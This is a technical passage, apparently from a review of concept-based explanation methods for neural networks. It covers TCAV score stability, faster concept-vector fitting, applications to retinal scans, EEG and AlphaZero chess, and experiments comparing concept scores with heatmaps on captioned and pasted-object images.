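$$P(\text{positive}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

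where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If $\mu$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, the probability is 69% with 25 images, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400. If $\mu$ is zero, the probability is 50% for every $N$. The estimates gather ever more tightly around zero, but half of them still fall on each side. The variance of the vote stays at 1/4, the largest possible value for a quantity between 0 and 1.

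Wenkmann and Garreau call photographs with sensitivities at or near zero "borderline points". These sensitivities all depend on the same concept vector, so their signs can flip together and change the score of the whole class. They warn that a user might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and reach different conclusions about whether a concept matters.

They measured the effect with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in ResNet-50, another classifier of photographs, using between 10 and 300 random images per fit. The variance of the vectors fell roughly as predicted, while the variance of the scores fell at first and then levelled off. At one layer, the fitted curve levels off at a variance of 0.00134, a standard deviation of about 0.04, which is too small to turn a clear result into a neutral one. In a model that predicts income from personal data, however, some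 of the fitted curves level off at a standard deviation of more than 0.25. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on the model and the concept.

Schnoor and colleagues replace each hard vote with a graded one. If $S_i$ is the sensitivity of photograph $i$ and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of that estimate, the photograph contributes

$$\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

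in place of 0 or 1, and the class score is the average of these values. The number $\kappa$ controls how sharply the vote rises from 0 to 1, and a very large $\kappa$ restores the original hard vote. With $\kappa = 1$, and no prior belief about the true sensitivity, the vote equals the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A sensitivity of 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.01 counts as 0.54, close to neutral.

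The graded vote measures how sure the user can be of an effect's sign, but it still doesn't measure the effect's size. With enough data, the user can be sure of the sign of even a tiny effect. If the standard deviation in the last example were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the same sensitivity of 0.001 would count as almost exactly 1, and ten such photographs would again score 1.0.

The graded vote with $\kappa = 1$ does not become steady for a truly neutral concept either. As the user collects more pictures, $S_i$ and $\tau_i$ shrink together, so their ratio varies as much as before. The vote is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and its variance stays at 1/12, a third of the hard vote's. A smaller $\kappa$ reduces the variance further but moves all scores closer to 0.5.

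In tests on bird photographs, with ten visual attributes and ten species, the original score consistently varied the most. Every method's variance, including the original score's, fell as the number of pictures rose from 40 to 400. Few real concepts are exactly neutral, so more data usually make the score more stable, though more slowly than they stabilize the vector. The graded vote barely changed the ranking of the concepts, and it can't correct a vector that points in the wrong direction.

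The two papers give different advice on how to use a fixed supply of pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs with a modest number of random images each, because averaging *s* independent scores divides the variance by *s*. Schnoor and colleagues recommend computing a single vector from all the pictures and using the graded vote. They object to splitting the pictures because each smaller set gives a noisier vector, which pulls the average towards 0.5.

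In the model above, splitting the pictures into smaller sets makes a real effect look weak. With $\mu$ at a tenth of $\sigma$, one fit on 400 pictures gives the right sign 98% of the time. Sixteen fits on 25 pictures each give an average vote of only 0.69, though this average varies less between repetitions. Splitting does help for a neutral concept, where it cuts the variance from 1/4 to 1/64. Schnoor and colleagues prove that setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ gives the same expected score as splitting into *s* sets, with no more variance and only one vector to fit. For a neutral concept, the variance is about a third lower than with splitting.

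Their proof assumes normally distributed vectors and a known amount of noise, which a user would have to estimate. Under those assumptions, the graded vote is the better choice. A user who keeps the original hard vote has more reason to follow Wenkmann and Garreau and also needs separate runs for the t-test.

### The cost of 500 fits

Most of the computing goes into fitting concept vectors and computing gradients. Computing the gradients takes a backward pass through part of the network for each zebra photograph. The gradients don't depend on the concept vector, so a user can compute them once per layer and reuse them with each newly fitted vector, whether it is for the same concept or another.

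*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) timed how long it takes to fit one vector with a support vector machine. The average was 44.7 seconds in Inception V3, whose layers had a mean of about 206,000 activations, and 135.4 seconds in ResNet-50. At those speeds, 500 refits for one concept at one layer would take about 6 hours in Inception V3 and 19 hours in ResNet-50. The researchers had no results for RegNetY, which has about 1.9 million activations per layer, because the computation exceeded four days.

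FastCAV skips the fitting. It averages the activations of the concept examples, subtracts the average over all the pictures, and scales the result to length 1. This gives the same direction as the difference between the two groups' averages, which is how we found the vector in the two-activation example above. One vector took 0.4 seconds in Inception V3 and 1.1 seconds in ResNet-50, which cuts the time for 500 refits to between 3 and 10 minutes. The paper reports an average speed-up of 46 times and a maximum of 64, although its timings for these two networks imply more than 100.

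The shortcut gives the same direction as a support vector machine only under strong assumptions, including that the activations in each group spread out equally in all directions. Real activations don't spread out this evenly, but the two methods still produced similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the network, where 1 means identical directions. FastCAV's vectors separated concept examples from random images about as accurately as the support vector machine's.

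FastCAV's vectors were also more stable. In Inception V3, when the researchers changed only the random images, the average cosine between vectors for the same concept was 0.80 with FastCAV and 0.34 with the support vector machine. A cosine of 0.34 is an angle of about 70 degrees. That is still much closer than chance would produce, since two random directions in so many dimensions would almost always be within a degree of perpendicular, but it shows how much a fitted vector can depend on the comparison images.

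Schmalwasser and colleagues also repeated the concept test on GoogLeNet for the class "ladybug". Both methods ranked "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged", especially in later layers. The researchers suggest that stripes matter because many ladybug photographs contain blades of grass, but the score can't confirm this because it discards location. They recommend at least 60 examples per concept, twice the number Kim and colleagues used for dumbbells.

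The faster method makes larger studies possible. In one, the team trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and computed vectors for a collection of textures after every round of training, each against 100 random sets. The vectors became more accurate as the network improved, and their accuracy jumped when the team lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. The vectors separated textures better in the early and middle layers than in the last ones.

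FastCAV does not reduce the computation needed for the gradients. Aslam and colleagues reduce it in E-TCAV by testing the layer just before the final weighted sum. At that layer, every photograph has the same sensitivity, the dot product of the class's weights and the concept vector, so the test needs no backward pass and no zebra photographs. They propose using this result in place of the scores of the last few layers before it. In their timings, this saved between 12.5% and 32% of the running time.

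The substitute layer is useful only if its scores agree with those of the layers it stands in for. Aslam and colleagues measure agreement as 1 minus the average difference between two layers' scores across concepts. When the vector was the difference of averages, agreement was above 0.75 in most of their tests. It was much lower for the concept "stripes" on ImageNet, which they tested on animal classes that included zebras. In ResNet-50, the second layer back from the substitute had an agreement of 0.66, and the fifth had 0.24. Finding the vector with a support vector machine instead raised these figures to 0.93 and 0.44, and the researchers recommend it for such cases. An agreement of 0.44 still means that the scores differ by 0.56 on average, so anyone interested in the fifth layer would have to test it directly.

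## Concepts from outside the training data: retinal scans, brain recordings and chess

In a concept test, the user's pictures define a concept such as "striped", so the user can test a network for concepts that were not used to build it. Kim and colleagues call this the key benefit of defining concepts by examples. This benefit combines four freedoms that are easy to confuse.

The concept doesn't have to be a class label or an input feature. GoogLeNet has an output for "apron" and none for "female", but a user can still test how sensitive the "apron" output is to the concept "female". A user can also test the concept of stripes without writing a formula that computes stripes from pixels, even though no single pixel shows whether a picture has them.

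The example pictures don't have to come from the training data, but this doesn't imply that the concept itself can be missing from it. A photograph of a striped awning may be new to the network, but the training data contained many stripes, on zebras among other things, which is probably why the network represents stripes so well.

Finally, the user can choose the concept after training. The classifier can therefore be trained on images without concept labels, unlike a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a fixed list of concepts and then computes the class from those predictions alone. Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, built both kinds of model to grade an eye disease. The bottleneck model needed photographs labelled with both the grade and the concepts, and only one collection, of 1,842 images, had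 labels for all six concepts they wanted. It graded 24.8% of a mixed test set correctly, while an ordinary network trained on more than 33,800 images without concept labels graded 81.2% correctly. An advantage of the bottleneck model is that a doctor can correct a concept it got wrong and see the grade change. On test images from its own collection, correcting the concepts in misgraded images raised the average accuracy across grades from 56.0% to 69.4%.

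A heatmap needs no concept labels, but it only scores the pixels of a single image. It can mark a spot on a retina without showing whether the spot is a haemorrhage, or whether its colour, shape or position mattered. Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, used heatmaps to test whether networks grade by the official signs. They trained other networks to outline the lesions, then counted the images in which the brightest part of the heatmap overlapped an outline. A single shared pixel counted as an overlap, so an overlap is weak evidence that a sign affected the grade.

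Doctors may still need information about location. Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, had nine ophthalmologists read 1,804 retinal images each. For patients with the disease, the doctors' accuracy was 47.5% unaided, 56.9% with the network's predicted grades and 61.5% with both grades and heatmaps. The heatmaps gave extra help with laser scars, which doctors often miss. But Biswas and colleagues note that grades and heatmaps together lowered accuracy for patients without the disease.

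### Signs of diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors use photographs of the back of the eye to grade it from level 0 (no disease) through mild, moderate and severe to level 4 (proliferative). Each level has its own signs. On the most common scale, level 1 means only microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Level 2 can include small haemorrhages and deposits within the retina. Level 4 means abnormal new vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel that fills the eye.

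Kim and colleagues tested a network whose only outputs were the five levels, so they had to supply the signs as concepts. At level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that belong there. Kim and colleagues abbreviated these signs, and *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) gives them in full as laser scars, bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel, and new vessels with fibrous tissue. The score was low for venous beading, an irregular swelling of the veins that isn't diagnostic of level 4. Venous beading helps define level 3, so it was a harder comparison than a concept with no link to the disease. But Kim and colleagues used relative concept vectors for these signs, so the low score may only mean that venous beading mattered less than the signs it was compared with.

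At level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should. A concept labelled HMA, which the paper describes as aneurysms, also scored high, although it is more common at level 2. The network often graded mild cases as moderate. The researchers consulted one doctor, who said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

The high score is consistent with the grading error, but it doesn't show that HMA caused the error. The score means that a small step towards HMA usually raises the level 1 logit, while the network predicts level 2 only if the level 2 logit is higher. Suppose the step raises the level 1 logit by 1. It moves mild cases towards the wrong grade if it also raises the level 2 logit by 3, but towards the right one if it raises that logit by only 0.5. The level 1 score is the same in both cases, so a user would have to compare the sensitivities of both logits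 on the same photographs to tell which is happening.

Storås and Sundgaard ran a similar test on their ordinary network. For each of six signs, they used 45 photographs with the sign and 20 different sets of 45 without it, and they balanced the other signs between the two groups. Microaneurysms had the highest score at level 1, and new vessels had the highest at level 4, the only level where they occur. At level 2, the highest score was for IRMA, a vessel abnormality that doctors mainly associate with level 3. The researchers then checked the photographs and found IRMA in several level 2 images. An unexpected concept score can therefore come from the data and its labels, and the same may be true of HMA.

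The study also shows that outside examples can be scarce. Only one collection had labels for new vessels and IRMA, and the network had trained on most of it. The network had probably already trained on many of the photographs used for these two signs, although not on their concept labels.

### Seizures and clenched fists

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The model's input is the voltage at each electrode at each instant, so a heatmap scores each electrode at each instant. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviews such maps for large EEG models, including versions of Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. Neurologists, however, describe recordings by rhythms and brain areas, which are patterns across many of these voltages.

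Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, applied the concept test to BENDR, a network that had learned from unlabelled hospital recordings. They adapted a simplified version of the network to two tasks. It detected seizures in 60-second windows with a balanced accuracy of 73%. It also identified which fist a person was closing or imagining closing from 4-second windows, reaching 83% on recordings from 105 people.

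For the seizure task, the concepts came from separate recordings with labeled events. Two of the concepts were types of periodic discharge, a sharp waveform that repeats at intervals, with one type occurring in one part of the brain and the other across most of it. Both had high scores at nearly all five layers tested, which agrees with the medical literature linking them to seizures. Isolated spikes followed by slow waves were significant only at the earliest layer.

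For the fist task, a concept was a brain area combined with a frequency band, such as alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles per second) in the right motor cortex. The researchers calculated their own labels from about 70 hours of recordings of people at rest. They cut the recordings into 4-second windows and estimated how much of the scalp signal came from each of 23 areas per hemisphere. Each window became an example of the area whose power in the band differed most from its average for that session, measured in standard deviations.

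The right side of the brain controls the left hand, and the scores matched this. Alpha activity in the right motor and somatosensory cortex scored significantly above 0.5 for "left fist" at all five layers, while the same area on the left scored significantly below 0.5 or showed no significant effect. By contrast, the primary visual cortex had no significant effect on either side, though two other visual areas did at the last layer. The researchers note that a visual cue prompted each movement, but say that explaining the result would take further experiments.

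Madsen and colleagues used stricter statistics than the original method. They compared each concept's scores with those of 50 sets of random examples, instead of only with 0.5. They also replaced the t-test with a rank test because the scores clearly weren't normally distributed.

The meaning of the anatomical concepts is less certain. The labels depended on the absolute difference from the average, so a window could count as "right motor cortex, alpha" because alpha power was unusually high or low. Alpha power tends to fall when an area becomes active, so the two cases have nearly opposite meanings. The score shows that the network responds to something in that area and band, but not whether higher or lower alpha power favours "left fist".

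### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. Its network receives a position as a stack of 8-by-8 grids and estimates the best move and the likely result. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched this network for human chess concepts. The network was trained without human games or labels for these concepts, so they came from outside the training data in a stronger sense than the retinal signs did.

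Many chess concepts have a formula, so nobody had to collect examples by hand. The researchers took components such as king safety and mobility from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and added 116 concepts of their own, including pins and forks. They computed each concept for positions from 100,000 human games. At each layer they then fitted a linear function that predicted the concept's value from the activations, and checked it on 30,000 positions they had held back. For concepts with a range of values, they measured success by

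$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2},$$

where $c_m$ is the concept's value in position $m$, $\hat{c}_m$ is the prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average value. A perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

The $r^2$ for Stockfish's overall score of a position exceeded 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards. Many concepts were easier to predict from the inner layers than from the board itself, which suggests that the network computes something related to them. Others, especially those about pawns, were hard to predict at any layer.

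In twelve of the positions with the most extreme errors, the prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out a pending capture because its search handles captures separately, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes the capture into account.

All of this measures whether a concept can be read from the activations, which is weaker than sensitivity because the fit never uses the network's output. McGrath and colleagues say their method finds correlation, not causation, and can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it. They also predicted how AlphaZero evaluates positions from differences in piece counts, and the weights settled close to the pieces' conventional values. This connects concepts with the output, but again only by correlation.

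Changing one chess concept at a time is difficult. If a threatened queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, so one concept can't change without the other.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested whether a version of AlphaZero could use concepts in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. One standard concept is the bridge, two pieces that the opponent can't keep apart. The researchers fitted linear classifiers to the program's activations and also built 100 boards for each concept. On the boards for helpful patterns such as the bridge, the program would win only if it played the moves the pattern called for. By the end of training, it could win with all of these patterns. This is good evidence that it can use them, but the study didn't test whether it does so through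 the directions that the classifiers found.

Researchers still commonly read concepts from a model's activations without testing whether the model uses them. For example, *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) fits linear classifiers for events such as apnoea to the activations of a sleep model, and uses them to describe what the model encodes.

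*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead tries to teach people a network's concepts. It extracts concepts from AlphaZero that don't appear in human games, and tests whether four top grandmasters can learn them from example positions.

### Directions for measured quantities

A tumour's cell nuclei aren't simply "large" or "not large", and dividing them into two groups discards information. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, keep the measurements. They replace the linear classifier with least-squares regression, which finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimize

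$$\sum_j (c_j - w \cdot a_j - b)^2,$$

where $c_j$ is the measurement for picture $j$ and $a_j$ is the picture's activations. The weights point in the direction in which the predicted measurement rises fastest.

Suppose four pictures have activations ($a_1$, $a_2$) of (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), and average nucleus areas of 30, 34, 33 and 37. The formula 23 + 4$a_1$ + 3$a_2$ fits all four exactly. Scaling the coefficients (4, 3) to length 1 gives the concept vector (0.8, 0.6). A positive sensitivity along this vector means a small step towards larger nuclei makes "tumour" more likely.

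Graziani and colleagues tested a network that labels small patches of breast lymph node tissue as tumour or not. They took their measurements from 300 patches in a separate collection, which had outlines of the nuclei but no tumour labels. Contrast, a measure of how strongly neighbouring pixels differ, had a TCAV score of 0.75 for "tumour". Correlation, which is higher when neighbouring pixels vary together, scored 0.1, so it pushed most patches towards "not tumour".

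The researchers also proposed a score that accounts for the quality of the fit. It multiplies the regression's $r^2$ by the mean of the sensitivities divided by their standard deviation, then rescales the results so that the strongest concept gets 1 or −1. Correlation scored −1 and contrast 0.25. Poor fits and inconsistent effects bring the score closer to zero, but it doesn't measure the size of an effect, since doubling every sensitivity would leave it unchanged.

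The adjustment mattered for the Euler coefficient, a measure of the shape of the nuclei. Its regression fit was so unstable that the researchers suspected its vectors were random directions. The usual significance test on TCAV scores did not exclude it, with a p-value of 0.01, at their limit, but the new score was close to zero.

### What the examples must satisfy

The network has to encode the concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat poor separation between concept examples and random images as a sign that the network hasn't learned the concept well enough. But the concept may be present at a different layer, or in a form that a linear fit misses. In AlphaZero, the $r^2$ for threats peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply, so testing only the last layer would have missed most of that information.

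The network also has to handle the examples sensibly. A network trained on photographs will produce activations for a textbook drawing of a microaneurysm, but they may not be anywhere near those for real microaneurysms. Preparing suitable examples can take a lot of work. Madsen and colleagues had to match electrodes across collections, resample the signals and filter out power-line noise. They also discarded about 90% of the hospital recordings they started with to find usable recordings of people at rest.

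A linear classifier can perfectly fit even a meaningless set of examples. With 45 concept examples and 45 comparison images, 89 activations are generally enough to separate the two groups, however the user divides the 90 pictures, and most layers have thousands of activations. Therefore, only accuracy on new pictures is informative. McGrath and colleagues guarded against this problem by also trying to predict random numbers from the activations.

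Accuracy on new pictures can also mislead if the examples share something irrelevant. Suppose every photograph with new vessels came from one clinic's camera and every comparison photograph from another's. The classifier could then sort new photographs from the two clinics correctly using only differences between the cameras, and the concept score would measure sensitivity to the camera. Storås and Sundgaard reduced this risk for new vessels and IRMA by taking both groups of photographs from the same collection.

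## Photographs with captions

Grading rules for eye disease suggest what a network should rely on, which may differ from what it does rely on. For a firmer check of their method, Kim and colleagues trained networks whose reliance on two concepts they could estimate without any explanation method. In slides for a conference talk, they call this a "sanity check experiment".

### Two ways to recognise a cab

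The researchers took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a word at the bottom of each. A network could learn the class from the object, the word or both. The noise level *p* was the chance that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct one. At *p* = 0 every cab photograph had the word "cab", at *p* = 0.3 about three in ten had a random word, and at *p* = 1 the captions were useless for identifying the class. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

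Kim and colleagues then tested each network on images without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network had used the picture, and if it fell, that the network had depended on the caption. They call the result an "approximated ground truth". It is only approximate because the test shows whether the picture is enough on its own, not whether it counts for more than the caption.

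Suppose the picture of a cab adds 3 to the cab logit and the word "cab" adds 5. The network still classifies every cab correctly without captions, even though the caption contributed more than the picture. But if the same picture carried the word "zebra", which adds 5 to the zebra logit, the network would classify it as a zebra. Only a test with misleading captions reveals this reliance on the caption. The problem is most serious at *p* = 0, where picture and caption always agree during training. It hardly arises at *p* = 1, because random words don't help the network classify the pictures.

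Each class needed two concept vectors, one for the picture and one for the caption. The examples for the picture concept were images of the class. For the caption concept, the researchers kept the caption and randomly shuffled all the other pixels, which preserves the colours but destroys the object. Shuffling also turns the background into static, so if the comparison images were ordinary photographs, the caption vector would point partly towards static and partly towards the caption. Using shuffled images without captions as the comparison would avoid this problem.

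### Scores for cabs and cucumbers

For cabs, accuracy without captions was high at every noise level, and so was the TCAV score for the picture concept. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise, as one would expect if unreliable captions made the network rely more on the picture. The TCAV score for the picture concept rose too. The paper doesn't report this comparison for zebras.

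The cab result is weak evidence, because any measure that always favoured the picture would have passed. The cucumber result is stronger, because the score had to change from one network to the next. But it includes only four networks, and four unrelated numbers would be in rising order one time in 24, so the trend is encouraging but not conclusive.

### Fifty people and 120 heatmaps

The researchers also tested whether heatmaps could convey the same information. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and used only the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Half of the heatmaps came from integrated gradients and half from SmoothGrad.

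Each person judged one network in six tasks, one for every combination of class and heatmap method, in random order. In each task, they saw four images with their heatmaps, then rated how important the picture was to the network and how important the caption was, each on a 10-point scale. They also rated their confidence on a 5-point scale. The study used 60 images and 120 heatmaps.

People rated the more important concept higher only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If the 300 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way, but it is probably wider because 50 people gave six answers each. The two ratings could tie, and the paper doesn't explain how ties were counted. If they counted as wrong, someone choosing both ratings at random would be right 45% of the time. People may have done slightly better than chance, but not by enough to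 make the heatmaps useful for judging which concept was more important.

The researchers also tested the ratings for each condition separately with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired ratings by size and checks whether they lean consistently one way. In more than half of the conditions, people's ratings either showed no significant difference or favoured the wrong concept. For cabs, the picture mattered more in both networks, but people rated the caption as more important at 0% noise, and their ratings showed no clear difference at 100%.

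People were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence did not indicate accuracy. Having two methods did not help either, because whenever one method's heatmaps led people to the right concept, the other's did not. Someone with an unfamiliar network would have had no way to know which method to trust.

### Adding up a map by eye

The heatmaps highlighted both the caption and the object, so people had to judge which region had the larger total. The conference slides include a similar question about a photograph that a network labels "cash machine": "Were there more pixels on the cash machine than on the person?" Most people can easily find the brightest spot in a picture, but comparing the totals of two regions of different sizes is much harder.

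In a hypothetical heatmap of 10,000 pixels, the caption covers 500 pixels with an average score of 0.004, and the rest of the image covers 9,500 with an average of 0.0004. The caption's scores add up to 500 × 0.004 = 2, and those of the rest of the image add up to 9,500 × 0.0004 = 3.8. The rest of the image therefore contributes nearly twice as much, even though the caption looks ten times brighter.

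A heatmap of absolute values makes the task even harder. If half of the caption's pixels scored +0.004 and half −0.004, the caption's total would be zero, but the heatmap would look the same as if they had all scored +0.004.

Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the signed pixel scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference in output between the image and a baseline. The researchers had placed the captions themselves, so they could have had a computer add up the scores inside and outside the caption, dividing that difference exactly between the caption and the rest of the image. The result would still depend on the baseline, but nobody would have had to judge it by eye.

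SmoothGrad has no such total, because its scores are averaged rates of change rather than contributions. Adding them up, even without error, would not give a viewer the pixels' combined contribution.

Smilkov and colleagues found that the choice of colours can also strongly change the impression a heatmap gives. A few pixels usually have far higher values than the rest, and without a limit they can leave the map almost entirely black. The researchers therefore recommend capping values at the 99th percentile. In the 10,000-pixel example, this would give the top 100 pixels the same colour, even if one of them scored 50 times as high as another.

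Captions may be especially likely to look important under integrated gradients, which multiplies each averaged derivative by the pixel's change from the baseline. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a black-and-white edge in the image can then produce an edge in the heatmap, even if the derivatives have none. Printed words have many such edges, so a faint, even response across the caption could appear as legible letters, and a viewer might easily conclude that the network reads the word.

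### An unequal comparison

The experiment compares participants' readings of heatmaps with the researchers' own readings of TCAV scores. Because participants never saw the TCAV scores, it can't establish that people understand them better than heatmaps. The later experiment on X-ray classifiers with a built-in shortcut did show people such scores.

The original paper is a better guide to what the study did than a later review co-written by one of the same researchers, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022). The review reports that people were "almost always" right when they had TCAV scores, but the original paper describes no group that was given them. The review also reports that 52% "of users" succeeded with heatmaps, while the original figure is a share of answers. It describes one of the two networks as depending on the text and the other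 on the object, but in the original paper, both networks relied mainly on the picture when classifying cabs.

A fairer test would either give both kinds of explanation to people or process both with software. TCAV reduces each concept to one number, so two scores are easy to compare. Totaling the heatmap values for the caption and for the picture would have made the heatmaps similarly easy to compare. The study supports the conclusion that people who look at a handful of these heatmaps can't reliably tell which of two regions matters more, and that their confidence doesn't indicate whether they are right. It doesn't show that the heatmaps lack the information, since they did well against a known truth in some of the experiments with objects pasted into scenes.

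The choice of methods limits the result too. Both heatmap methods score individual pixels, and the study didn't include coarser maps such as Grad-CAM. Kim and colleagues were also testing heatmaps against a method they had invented, although Kim, Viégas and Wattenberg had helped create SmoothGrad, a heatmap method.

### Letters in coloured squares

De Santis and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with a better test of the ground truth. They used the same three classes but replaced the captions with tags, each a letter in a coloured square: a purple "Z" for zebras, a magenta "T" for taxis and a cyan "C" for cucumbers. The size and position of the square varied at random. They trained five networks, each on a collection in which a different share of the images had tags (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%).

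To find out whether the object or the tag mattered more, they gave each network 200 wrongly tagged images per class. Taxis carried the "Z", cucumbers the "T" and zebras the "C". Unlike in the test without captions, the object and the tag now indicated different classes, so a network would answer correctly only if it relied mainly on the object. Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks called taxis.

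The concept vectors were also cleaner. For the "T" tag, the researchers compared random images carrying a "T" with images of the three classes carrying the other two letters. Both groups had tags, so the vector represented the particular letter rather than the presence of a coloured square.

TCAV scores matched the truth for the network trained without tags. The other networks had high scores for both objects and tags, even as their accuracy on the wrongly tagged images fell. These results seriously qualify the earlier success with cucumbers. De Santis and colleagues blame the score's use of signs alone, which hides how much each concept contributes.

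The choice of layer may have made this worse. The researchers tested the last convolutional layer, which feeds into an averaging step. Aslam and colleagues showed that if only a weighted sum comes after the averaging, a single fit can only score 0 or 1.

The team's own method, which does measure size, followed the truth more closely. To compare it with heatmaps, they asked GPT-5, a language model that accepts images, whether the object or the tag mattered more. GPT-5 judged 60 images of cucumbers and taxis under two networks, one trained without tags and one trained with a tag on every image, which gave 120 answers per method. "Don't know" counted as wrong.

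| Explanation | Cucumber correct | Taxi correct | Overall correct | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | 96.67% | 100% | 98.33% | 0.83% |
| Grad-CAM | 60% | 83.33% | 71.67% | 15% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.67% | 80% | 65.83% | 0% |

With integrated gradients, GPT-5 was close to chance on cucumbers but well above it on taxis. A study of only one of these classes could therefore have made the method look useless or fairly good. Grad-CAM did better than its overall figure suggests, because GPT-5 was right in 84% of the cases it answered.

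De Santis and colleagues take the result as support for the human study's conclusion that heatmaps alone can mislead. But a language model may not have the same difficulties with a heatmap as a person does. The task was also easier with Visual-TCAV, which gave a separate map, a number and example images for each concept. GPT-5 could compare two numbers, while for each of the other methods it had to interpret a single map.

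### When nobody suspects the caption

In both experiments, the researchers added the caption or tag themselves, so they knew which two concepts to compare. Someone who receives a finished network may not suspect that captions matter until they see a heatmap that highlights the letters. The human study didn't test this possible advantage of heatmaps, because its questions already named the caption as a possibility.

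Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score that can warn a user of missing concepts. It first measures how closely each image's activations line up with each concept vector on the user's list. It then finds the best accuracy the rest of the network can achieve when it receives only information reconstructed from those measurements. With $a_c$ for that accuracy, $a_f$ for the network's normal accuracy and $a_r$ for the accuracy of random guessing, the score is

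$$\eta = \frac{a_c - a_r}{a_f - a_r}.$$

For three equally common classes, random guessing is right a third of the time. If the network's accuracy is 93% and only 53% is achievable from the listed concepts, the score is about 0.33. Something important is missing from the list, though the score doesn't identify it.

This check could fail on the captioned photographs with no noise, where the word always matches the object. If the layer represents both, the picture concepts alone are enough to predict the network's answer, so the score could be close to 1 even for a network that relied entirely on captions. Detecting that the caption concepts were left out would require images with missing or misleading captions.

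A network may not use a planted shortcut as intended. De Santis and colleagues put a "Z" on every zebra in their fully tagged training collection, but the network classified an image as a zebra whenever it had neither a "T" nor a "C", with or without a "Z". Visual-TCAV gave the "Z" almost no importance, and neither Grad-CAM nor integrated gradients highlighted it. The network relied on the absence of two letters. A heatmap has no pixels to mark for an absence, and a test of the letter "Z" doesn't measure it.

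## Objects pasted into scenes

In the caption experiment, people had to compare two regions of a heatmap by eye. A computer can make the comparison if it is given the pixels that belong to each concept. In *BIM*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a benchmark for this by cutting objects out of one photo collection and pasting them into scenes from another, so they knew the outline of every object. They trained the networks so that they would also know whether each network relied on the objects. Kim had helped invent TCAV, one of the methods they compared.

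### One set of images, two sets of labels

The benchmark combines 10 kinds of object, such as dogs, with 10 kinds of scene, such as bamboo forests, in 100,000 images. Every kind of object appears equally often in every kind of scene. The researchers rescaled each object and pasted it at a random position, so some pictures look unnatural.

Each image has two labels. One network learned to name the object and another learned to name the scene, from the same pictures. Because the object gives no clue to the scene, the scene network has nothing to gain from using it. The truth is therefore clearer than for the captioned photographs without noise, where word and picture always agreed. Tests on altered images confirmed it:

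| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in scenes | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scenes without objects | 9.7% | 93.6% |
| Objects on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so each network performed at about chance without the part of the image it was trained to classify. The logits could still change without affecting accuracy, so the researchers also compared each network's outputs with and without the irrelevant part. When both predictions were correct, the outputs were almost identical.

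Both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds. The scene network may therefore still encode dogs in its inner layers even though it doesn't use them to classify scenes, which makes it a hard case for a concept test.

### From a heatmap to one number

A heatmap becomes a per-concept metric when a computer averages its scores inside the object's outline. Let $e_{a,b}$ be the heatmap's score for the pixel at $(a,b)$, and let $m_{a,b}$ be 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. The object's score for one image is

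$$g = \frac{\sum_{a,b} m_{a,b}\,e_{a,b}}{\sum_{a,b} m_{a,b}}.$$

Yang and Kim then average $g$ over many correctly classified images to get $G$. A low $G$ in the scene network isn't enough to show that a method works, because a blank heatmap would also have one. Different methods also use different scales, so 0.3 might be a high score for one and a low score for another. The researchers therefore use the model contrast score, the difference between the two networks:

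$$\mathrm{MCS} = G_{\text{object network}} - G_{\text{scene network}}.$$

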